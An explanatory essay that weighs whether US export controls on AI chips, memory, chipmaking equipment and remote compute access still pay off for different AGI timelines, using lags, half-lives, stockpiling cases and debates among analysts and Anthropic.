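# Do Sanctions on AI Chips Keep Their Value if AGI Is Near or the Sanctions Erode?

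## Chip sanctions, AGI timelines and why timing matters

Sanctions on AI hardware are government restrictions on a country's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, to the parts and machines used to make them, or to rented time on chips abroad. The US measures against China are the most extensive. They began in earnest in October 2022 and have changed every year since. Most are export controls, which require a company to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, for a license to ship a listed product. BIS can refuse the license.

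BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls mostly on military grounds, but also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Many supporters now have a larger concern, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the controls as half of a strategy to get the United States to AGI well ahead of China. The other half is building up American and allied computing capacity. If that is the aim, the sanctions have to be working at a particular time, but nobody knows when that will be, and sanctions take time to have an effect and later wear off.

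### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images on screens and AI researchers took up around 2010 to 2012. The computing power they supply is called compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI and explains why governments target compute. Chips are physical objects that a seller can keep from a buyer, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. Compute is also easy to measure, and it is hard to hide at scale because large AI projects often need thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power.

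A model needs compute twice over. In training, it learns from vast amounts of data by adjusting its internal numbers, and this is the hungriest part of development. CSIS puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 GPUs and reports expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030. Running the finished model, which the field calls inference, takes far less for any one answer, but the bill grows with every user and every copy. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* quotes, said that "to some extent, training a model does effectively nothing": the economic and military gains come from using it widely. (ICLE is the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, and its brief dates from early 2025.)

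So a chip shortage can limit how widely a country uses AI while barely affecting the quality of its best models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes signs of this in China. Chinese models scored close to American ones on standard tests, yet the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. The evidence is mixed, though, because the same article cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, many in badly run data centers.

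Chips vary a lot in computing power, so analysts convert counts of them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip Nvidia released in 2022, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as two H100-equivalents.

Very few companies can make any of this. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. The processors draw data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips placed next to them. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. A commenter on David Manheim's *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025) put the market shares at about 90 percent for Nvidia in data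 center GPUs, about 90 percent for TSMC in the most advanced processors and 100 percent for ASML in EUV machines. A government with influence over any of these firms can cut off a supply that has no ready substitute.

### Four things a government can withhold

The simplest sanction bans sales of finished chips. It stops new purchases but doesn't affect the installed stock, the chips that a country's firms already run. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic and favors strict controls, discussed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of several models in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought that one of those models, the H800, had probably reached China before BIS banned it in October 2023. Such chips keep working after a ban until they wear out or become too outdated to be worth the electricity.

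A government can also withhold memory and other parts. This affects the chips that the target designs for itself, because a processor is of little use for advanced AI without fast memory beside it. AI Frontiers reported that in mid-2025 Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it or its partners had bought or smuggled from abroad.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips the sanctioned country can make for itself some years later, but they don't affect this year's supply of imported chips. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at what the industry calls the 16- or 14-nanometer generation (smaller numbers are newer). For Chinese-owned factories working at that level or beyond, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", which means it rejects license applications unless there is a special reason to approve them.

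WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting. The chips stay where they are, and the customer connects over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It therefore appeared that Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the best chips could rent them in neighboring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of American AI chips.

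Washington has two ways to restrict sales by foreign companies such as TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung. It can persuade allied governments to adopt similar rules, as Japan and the Netherlands did for chipmaking equipment after October 2022. It can also use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology. Both approaches meet some resistance. ICLE explains Dutch reluctance by pointing out that ASML made 29 percent of its 2023 sales in China.

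### The US rules from 2019 to 2026

- 2019: The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which by AI Frontiers' account would have been the first in China.
- October 2022: BIS required licenses for sending China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended the rules to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.
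- December 2024: BIS brought high-bandwidth memory under control, a step that Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reads as closing off possible workarounds.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide.
- April 2025: The Trump administration required licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and by July it had told Nvidia that it would grant them, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).
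- May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) the next month replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.
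- November 2026: BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and began requiring licenses where data centers anywhere in the world give Chinese companies remote access to more than about 750 H100 chips' worth of computing power, by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Until 2025, nearly every change to the sanctions tightened them. Since then, they have been both tightened and loosened, sometimes within a few months, and the replacement that the administration promised in May 2025 took a year and a half to appear. In the meantime, Reuters notes, data centers that could rent computing power to Chinese companies multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

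### Too late if AGI is near, worn out if it is far off

Chip sanctions are hardly ever worthwhile, according to one short argument based on AGI timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Manheim opens by saying that if timelines are short "it's too late", and that if they are long, the winners will be whoever benefits most from AI, wherever the chips come from. The essay is chiefly about where factories and power plants are built, but the argument applies to sanctions with little change. If AGI is near, a new sanction cannot change who has the chips in time, and if AGI is far off, smuggling and Chinese factories will have eroded the sanction before it matters. After an exchange with readers, Manheim added a note conceding that export controls on chips probably do matter, even if policy on chip production does not.

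The second half of the objection has prominent supporters. ICLE cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who holds that controls mainly create competition in an industry the United States dominates, and Patel, who predicted that the restrictions would let China win in the long run unless AI made a big difference soon. But on the first half, ICLE's brief takes the opposite view from Manheim's essay, presenting AGI within two or three years as the situation in which chip controls are most useful.

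These two positions seem to contradict each other mostly because they are about different sanctions. ICLE was weighing controls that were already more than two years old, while the objection is about measures that have yet to start.

A sanction's effect rises and then falls. At first there is a lag, because the target's firms can still use the chips they have and the orders already on the way. The effect then grows to a peak as the gap widens between the compute the target has and the compute it would have had without the sanction. After that, the effect erodes as the target finds ways around the rules, makes substitutes or learns to do more with fewer chips. A change of policy in the sanctioning country can also erode it, often faster. One way to measure the effect is in months of delay, meaning how much later the target reaches a given level of compute than it would have without the sanction.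 The effect's half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, describes how fast it erodes.

Take a sanction with invented numbers. A government imposes it in January 2027. It starts to bite in January 2028, climbs steadily to a peak of 12 months of delay in January 2030, and from then on has a half-life of two years. What it has achieved when AGI arrives depends on the arrival date:

| AGI arrives in January of | Where the sanction stands | Months of delay at that date |
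|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Only starting to bite | 0 |
| 2029 | Halfway to its peak | 6 |
| 2030 | At its peak | 12 |
| 2032 | Fading | 6 |
| 2034 | Fading | 3 |
| 2036 | Nearly gone | 1.5 |

The objection is right about the top row and more or less right about the bottom row, but it leaves out the years in between. How many of those years there are, and how much delay the sanctions cause in them, depends on the lag, the height of the peak and the half-life. These are empirical quantities, and they differ between a ban on chips and a ban on lithography machines.

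If the government had imposed the same sanction two years earlier, in January 2025, the whole curve would shift two years earlier. If AGI arrived in January 2028, the delay would then be the full 12 months instead of zero, which is ICLE's case for controls already in force. If AGI arrived in January 2032, the delay would be only 3 months instead of 6. Acting early lengthens the delay if AGI comes soon and shortens it if AGI comes late, at least where the target begins working around a sanction from the day it starts.

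Real curves are less smooth than this one, because a policy reversal like that on the H20 chip can remove an effect within months, and a tightening can restore one. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) described the October 2023 tightening as a way to close loopholes and keep the earlier controls durable.

The date of AGI is no more certain. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, a window with about a year left. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in a conversation from early 2025 that ICLE quotes, settled on 2030 or a little after. Definitions of AGI also vary in how much they require, so two forecasts with different dates may not disagree. A timeline is more useful as a set of probabilities over dates than as a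 single year. A sanction's expected effect is then an average over the rows of a table like the one above, with each row weighted by its probability.

Future sanctions, those not yet decided, come in two forms. Some are new measures on their way into force. The Chip Security Act, for example, is a bill meant to stop the diversion of US chips to China and other adversaries, partly by requiring checks on where the chips are. It was already moving through Congress in April 2026, when Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described it. In late November, Reuters reported that it might go into the annual defense bill, which Congress was expected to pass in December. Those months add to the lag in the table, which is measured only from when a rule takes effect.

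Other sanctions are only threatened. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, as The Vanguard USA reported. A government can also suspend a finished rule and keep it as a threat. In September 2025 BIS extended the blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies on it. After trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 10, 2026, as *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explained. Such threats let trade continue and give the government something to bargain with. They also give the other side time to prepare. If a country uses that time to stockpile chips and line up other suppliers, the sanction starts to erode before it takes effect.

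## What a lead in computing power is for, and when it has to exist

The value of a 12-month delay in China's computing power depends entirely on what the United States can do in that time, and different uses have different deadlines. Supporters of chip sanctions have at least three goals, which they often conflate: reaching AGI before China, having more compute than China when AGI arrives, and having more compute in the years that follow.

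### Three goals with different deadlines

Most of the political language is about reaching AGI first. CSIS reports a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the same premise, that whoever reaches something like AGI will win by using it for strategic gain.

A sanction serves this goal only if it works before AGI arrives, while developers are still running experiments and training the decisive model. It also has to limit how much compute a single developer can gather, which is harder than limiting the national total. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but thought these totals mattered little. At the time, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs. China could match that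 by pooling its chips, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Pooling would stop working only once a single model needed millions of chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to a factory's production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't build many or build them cheaply. If AGI comes early and takes one very large training run, sanctions are therefore a weak way to reach it first.

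The second goal concerns what a country can do with AGI on the day it has it. In an essay reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei expected the clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of an AI, each at superhuman speed. If American and Chinese developers finished equally good models in the same week, the country with more chips would start with more copies. A sanction therefore serves this goal only if it has reduced the sanctioned country's total stock of installed chips by that date.

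The third goal has no single date by which the lead must exist. Once AI can do most intellectual work, a country's compute roughly sets how many AI workers it can employ and how many experiments they can run. Chips wear out and better ones come on sale, so the lead lasts only if the country keeps renewing it.

A late sanction can therefore still be useful. If AGI arrives in January 2028, the hypothetical sanction from the previous section, imposed in January 2027, will have achieved nothing by then, so it fails the first two goals. But the delay it causes grows over the next two years, and during that time China has fewer AI workers than it otherwise would. Calling the sanction too late assumes that nothing after AGI's arrival matters.

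That assumption could be right. If the first country to reach AGI gains an advantage that nobody can undo, the chips of 2030 make no difference. AGI might also shorten the sanction's half-life, because China could use very capable AI to design substitutes faster. The third goal makes late sanctions worth considering, but it doesn't make them as good as early ones.

### Do ten times the chips mean ten times the workers?

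Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, argued for the third goal in the comments on *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. If the United States keeps ten times China's compute, he wrote, it will have ten times as many AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if the two countries' models are equally good. He also expected the American agents to be better. He thought a compute lead of two or three years could be decisive even without runaway self-improvement, because better AI helps engineers design chips, cool data centers and find new materials.

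The number of agents a country can run is the compute it sets aside for them divided by the compute each agent needs. A country's lead in compute therefore gives it an equal lead in agents if both countries set aside the same share of their compute and their agents need the same amount. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, each country uses half of them to run agents, and each agent needs one H100-equivalent. The United States can then run 5 million agents and China 500,000, a ratio of ten to one. If Chinese engineers halve the compute an agent needs, China can run 1 million and the ratio falls to five to one. If many Chinese chips sit idle, the ratio rises again.

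Ten times as many workers may also produce less than ten times as much. In work such as answering customers or searching software for flaws, output probably grows nearly in proportion to the number of agents. Research output may grow more slowly, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for results. If it grew with the square root of the number of workers, ten times the workers would produce about 3.2 times the output. The square root is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual relationship for AI agents.

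In AI research, the country with more chips gets its results sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that the companies with the most compute can run more of the best AIs to speed up their own work. The gap between models could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the gains from this speedup "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, compute policy researcher Lennart Heim said he expects the line between training a model and running it to blur, because developers already use finished models to produce data and feedback for training new ones.

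David Manheim argues in the original post that the gains go to whoever uses AI most. For ordinary business, this is a good reply to Wildeford, because a Chinese factory can pay for an American model just as an American factory can. It is a weaker reply for armies, cyber operations and AI research, where a government would hardly want to depend on a service that a rival's companies could switch off. Wildeford's argument is strongest for those uses, though the ratio of results is probably smaller than ten to one.

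### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei's January 2025 essay is the best-known argument for tying chip sanctions to a date, and it draws on all three goals. Amodei argued that the AI he expected in 2026 or 2027 would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have both by then. Whether China would too depended on export controls, because a few tens of thousands of chips are easy to smuggle but a million are not.

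If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which both countries have powerful AI. He doesn't expect the balance to last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, he expects a "unipolar" world, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei presents the lasting lead only as a possibility, although much of the argument depends on it.

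Amodei's threshold of millions of chips needs restating, because CSIS projected that China would already have that many AI chips by the end of 2025, before his window opened. The projection included about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. His argument still works if the threshold is millions of H100-equivalents that one developer can use together. But a sanction can fail to keep China below that threshold even when a plain count of chips suggests it is working.

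The forecast dates have slipped somewhat. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come within one to two years, which puts the early end of his range in 2027 instead of 2026, a year that is now nearly over. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He still said the critical levels of capability lay ahead.

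So far the world is neither unipolar nor evenly bipolar. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead in models was "at least several months".

### Eight possible worlds

Amodei's argument assumes that AI will become extremely powerful, that copying it without the chips is hard, and that China is trying to build it. In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat all three as open questions. Sullivan was US national security adviser when the 2022 controls came in, and Feldman was a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a reprint of their article.

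Three questions, each with two possible answers, give eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself, or will level off for an extended period with uneven abilities. The second is whether a rival can copy breakthroughs quickly. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced models or is content to imitate them and spread them widely.

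| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | What the article implies for chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the supply chain |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect compute, models and talent; no separate advice on controls |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise a way to buy time |
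| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | No direct advice; Washington might use a short lead to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Still valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | No direct advice; keep critical parts of the industry at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and possibly harmful to the spread of American AI |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | No direct advice; concentrate on spreading American AI |

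The article gives definite advice on controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing, but China's actual plan may fall somewhere between racing and not racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production and meanwhile accepts models that trail by one or two years. Under this strategy, smuggling and stolen technology keep the gap from growing to four or five years. US sanctions would then aim to widen a gap that China has already accepted, and would need to last the ten years.

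In World 3, the value of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed its own chips, a ban on American ones achieves almost nothing. If Chinese developers copy by theft, or by training their own models on the answers of American ones, they still need chips to run the copied models. Sullivan and Feldman think controls would then buy time and slow the spread of the technology. This would do little to help the United States reach AGI first, but it could still leave it with more AI workers than China for some years.

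Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst worlds, especially World 1. Sullivan is defending a policy he helped make, but his framework is as useful to opponents of the controls as to supporters.

### Whether the case depends on superintelligence

The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) defended the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. It argued that a blockade of the best chips might have made sense if superintelligence were only a few years off and only those chips could produce it. But scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and more compute, "seems to have hit a wall". The commentary added that models were becoming hard to tell apart and that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a good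 one entirely on domestic chips. Under those conditions, it argued, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

The premise soon stopped being true. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can independently find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says that access to the model allowed the Firefox browser's developers to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

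METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published broader evidence in November in an assessment of research at Anthropic based on internal data. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of test results (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall estimate was also about double, but it said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version. Even a figure of 1.3, though, would mean that progress sped up in the year when it had supposedly stalled.

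One part of the Brookings argument has better support. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in 2026, and it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Larger training runs alone therefore don't explain it. But this is a weak argument for selling China more chips, because the AI that assists researchers also runs on chips.

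The conclusion would be doubtful even if the premise had held. World 5 has no superintelligence, and Sullivan and Feldman still find controls valuable there as long as copying is hard and China is racing. Controls lose most of their value when copying is easy, and slow progress does not by itself make copying easy. Brookings's strongest evidence is therefore the Zhipu model built on Chinese chips, which bears on how quickly China can do without American ones.

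### A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a date and a size for the lead. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American company releases a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster.

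Anthropic measures the lead by the quality of models, while the months of delay in the previous section refer to compute. A Chinese developer that makes good use of its chips could be two years behind in compute and one year behind in models. Anthropic says more compute leads to better models because it allows more experiments, which produce better methods. The company cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, close to the ratio in Wildeford's argument.

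Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, so the paper is mostly about the second and third goals, even though it uses a fixed date.

Anthropic has a financial interest in the sanctions because they hold back its Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, was preparing to go public, and had put its potential market at $30 trillion. This interest doesn't make the claims in Anthropic's paper false, but it is a reason to check them against figures from other sources.

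Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He asked why Amodei's 2026 had become 2028, and said that AGI had always been two years away in his time in the field. The comparison is a little unfair, because Amodei's window ran to the end of 2027, and a company that expects AI to have arrived by 2028 has not necessarily moved its date. But the early end of the range did slip, and a government that had timed a sanction for 2026 would have chosen the wrong date.

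Ding's stronger objection is that AGI may spread slowly once it exists. Anthropic says an army could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", but Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics and less through new weapons. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls bring less benefit and their slow drawbacks matter more, above all the growth of a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

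One reader replied that Ding hardly considers that AI might improve very quickly by improving itself. METR's findings, published about five months later, strengthen that reply, but only for research inside one AI company. They don't show that an army or a steel mill can reorganize twice as fast.

### Forecasts of AGI, and of its effects

Several current forecasts are about the automation of AI research, a milestone just before AGI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Anthropic's AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

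METR itself gave no date for AGI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but was not confident of this. The company targets come from firms that gain from seeming close to AGI, and the extrapolation assumes that a recent trend will continue.

Faster progress also makes a modest lead in time a larger lead in ability, for as long as the lead lasts. If models keep improving at 1.9 times the old pace, a country whose models trail by 12 months is missing what used to be almost 23 months of progress.

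Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take fast progress seriously but expect people and organizations to determine how quickly it has effects. For example, a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is a reason not to assume that METR's doubling, which concerns well-specified tasks, applies to all tasks.

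If organizations adopt AI slowly, reaching AGI a year early matters much less, because neither country could use it fully in that year. Having more compute during the following decade would matter more, since a country that uses AI everywhere needs chips to run it. Slow adoption weakens the case for a sanction that peaks early and fades within a few years. It strengthens the case for one that starts late and lasts, provided organizations still adopt AI fast enough to use the extra chips.

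### A lead or an agreement

All three goals assume that whoever has the AI also controls it. Without that control, reaching AGI first has little value. Manheim doubts the assumption holds in the fastest scenarios. In the discussion with Wildeford, he wrote that if AI takes off within a couple of years, the critical task is probably worldwide cooperation to keep people from losing control of it, and fights over hardware would do more harm than good.

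Amodei shares the worry but draws a different conclusion. In his September essay, he calls on companies to slow the improvement of their models. He believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach the critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

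On this view, a lead lets a country slow down without falling behind. A country whose models are 18 months ahead could lose a year and still be in front, while one only several months ahead could not. By Anthropic's estimate of the current lead, the United States could not stay ahead through the delay Amodei wants unless it first widened the lead or China slowed down too. He would like both, but widening the lead may make it harder to get China to slow down. Ding argues that tighter chip controls undermine cooperation on safety, and he isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

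Sullivan and Feldman also think an agreement would be hard to keep. When superintelligence is possible and copying is difficult, each side would gain too much by breaking it. They see somewhat better prospects when copying is easy, since both governments would fear what terrorists or rogue states might do with the technology.

Chip controls have not ruled out all cooperation so far. American and Chinese officials planned talks on AI safety for September 2026, and in his November essay Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline the two countries would use to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline requires much less of either country than a slowdown that both would have to verify.

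## How soon sanctions take effect, and how earlier sanctions faded

David Manheim's claim that chip policy comes too late for an early AGI was originally about construction. He argued that a policy on chip factories and power plants adopted in 2025 would change little before 2028. That argument is sound for factories, but most sanctions take effect in less time than it takes to build one.

### What Manheim conceded

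Peter Wildeford first objected that "short" and "long" timelines leave out most of the possible dates for AGI. He agreed that China could probably catch up a long way in chip manufacturing after 2035, but argued that controls matter if AGI arrives at any time in the ten years before that.

Manheim accepted that he had oversimplified, and gave his expectations for different takeoff dates. If takeoff, the point when AI progress becomes very fast, comes almost immediately, chip sanctions can only protect a very short lead. If it is two to six years away, the factories that will matter are already planned or under construction, and Chinese companies will get around a ban by smuggling or leasing chips. If it comes after 2035, he expected Chinese investment to have swamped Western production by then. He added that the deadline for sanctions is takeoff, not the eventual outcome. That leaves them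 less time than a forecast of the outcome would suggest.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote a proposal for a registry of AI chips, replied that sanctions on different products take effect at different speeds. He estimated that a chip ban decided in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and a ban on chipmaking equipment by about 2030. Manheim accepted both dates but still thought an effect in 2030 was irrelevant to anyone who expects AGI in 2029 or 2030, since events would already be under way by then.

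Manheim also largely gave up his assumption that compute is a commodity that Chinese firms could rent as easily as buy. Grunewald had pointed out that large developers prefer chips they own or control exclusively, because of cost, certainty and the freedom to configure the cluster. Chinese privacy law also makes it harder to use data centers abroad.

After these concessions, the remaining dispute is about equipment sanctions if AGI comes before about 2030. Manheim is right if the aim is to reach AGI first, but a shortage that begins in 2030 could still serve the goal of having more compute in the years afterward.

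### From a ban to a weaker model

Grunewald estimates that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. A ban in January 2027 would therefore not affect models that Chinese companies were already training on chips they had. The first computing capacity lost would have come online between July 2027 and January 2028, and the first model affected would have come out between January 2028 and July 2029. A shortage would affect the running of finished models sooner, because a chip can serve users as soon as it is installed.

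| Sanction on | Lag until the supply of compute falls | Lag until new models suffer | New models suffer, if imposed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 30 months | 2028 to mid-2029 |
| High-bandwidth memory, chip-design software | In between | In between | In between |
| Chipmaking equipment | Roughly 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | Around 2032 |

The last column adjusts Grunewald's 2025 estimates for a sanction imposed now. The equipment row is based largely on one case, the EUV machine that the Dutch government kept from SMIC in 2019. Grunewald thinks the ban was visibly limiting SMIC as early as 2023, four years later. In the meantime, SMIC printed fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. The ban therefore made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive without stopping production.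 The four-year figure is rough because the United States added its own equipment controls in October 2022, which may have caused some of SMIC's trouble in 2023.

The same ban is also the best example of a lasting sanction. Grunewald wrote in 2025 that China would probably lack EUV machines for at least another five years.

Grunewald and Manheim also disagreed about how long it takes to design a chip and build a factory. Grunewald estimated that designing an AI chip takes 1.5 to 2 years, and that building a factory takes 2 to 3 years in Taiwan or 4 in Arizona. Manheim counted from the first decision and got longer times. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and produced the first chips there about five years later. Nvidia had already published plans for a chip generation due in late 2028, which suggests that design work starts well over two years ahead.

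These building times delay the effect of an equipment sanction, because it only affects factories that would have opened or expanded some years later. They also prolong the effect of a ban on finished chips. If a ban starts to affect models within one to two and a half years and a new factory takes four or five, the target has a gap of roughly two to four years before new factories can replace the banned chips. China's gap is shorter because it began expanding its chip industry long before the latest rules.

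Manheim and Grunewald still disagree about what happens after the gap. Manheim expects Chinese subsidies to win over a decade or more. Grunewald replied that China was on course to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. He thinks controls could limit Chinese compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. His spending figures are good evidence that China had not yet pulled ahead, but a single year's figures are little help in predicting the mid-2030s.

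### Buying ahead

Grunewald's lags are for a target that does nothing before the ban. In practice, governments announce rules before they enforce them, and companies use that time to prepare.

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest case of goods reaching China before a sanction took full effect. BIS announced controls on this memory on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Buyers and sellers were ready because press reports had predicted the rule for months.

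By Patel and colleagues' count, China had gathered 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. At that ratio, the December shipments alone would supply about 860,000 chips, more than the 805,000 AI chips of all types that they expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Four weeks' notice therefore gave Huawei enough stacks for about a year of production.

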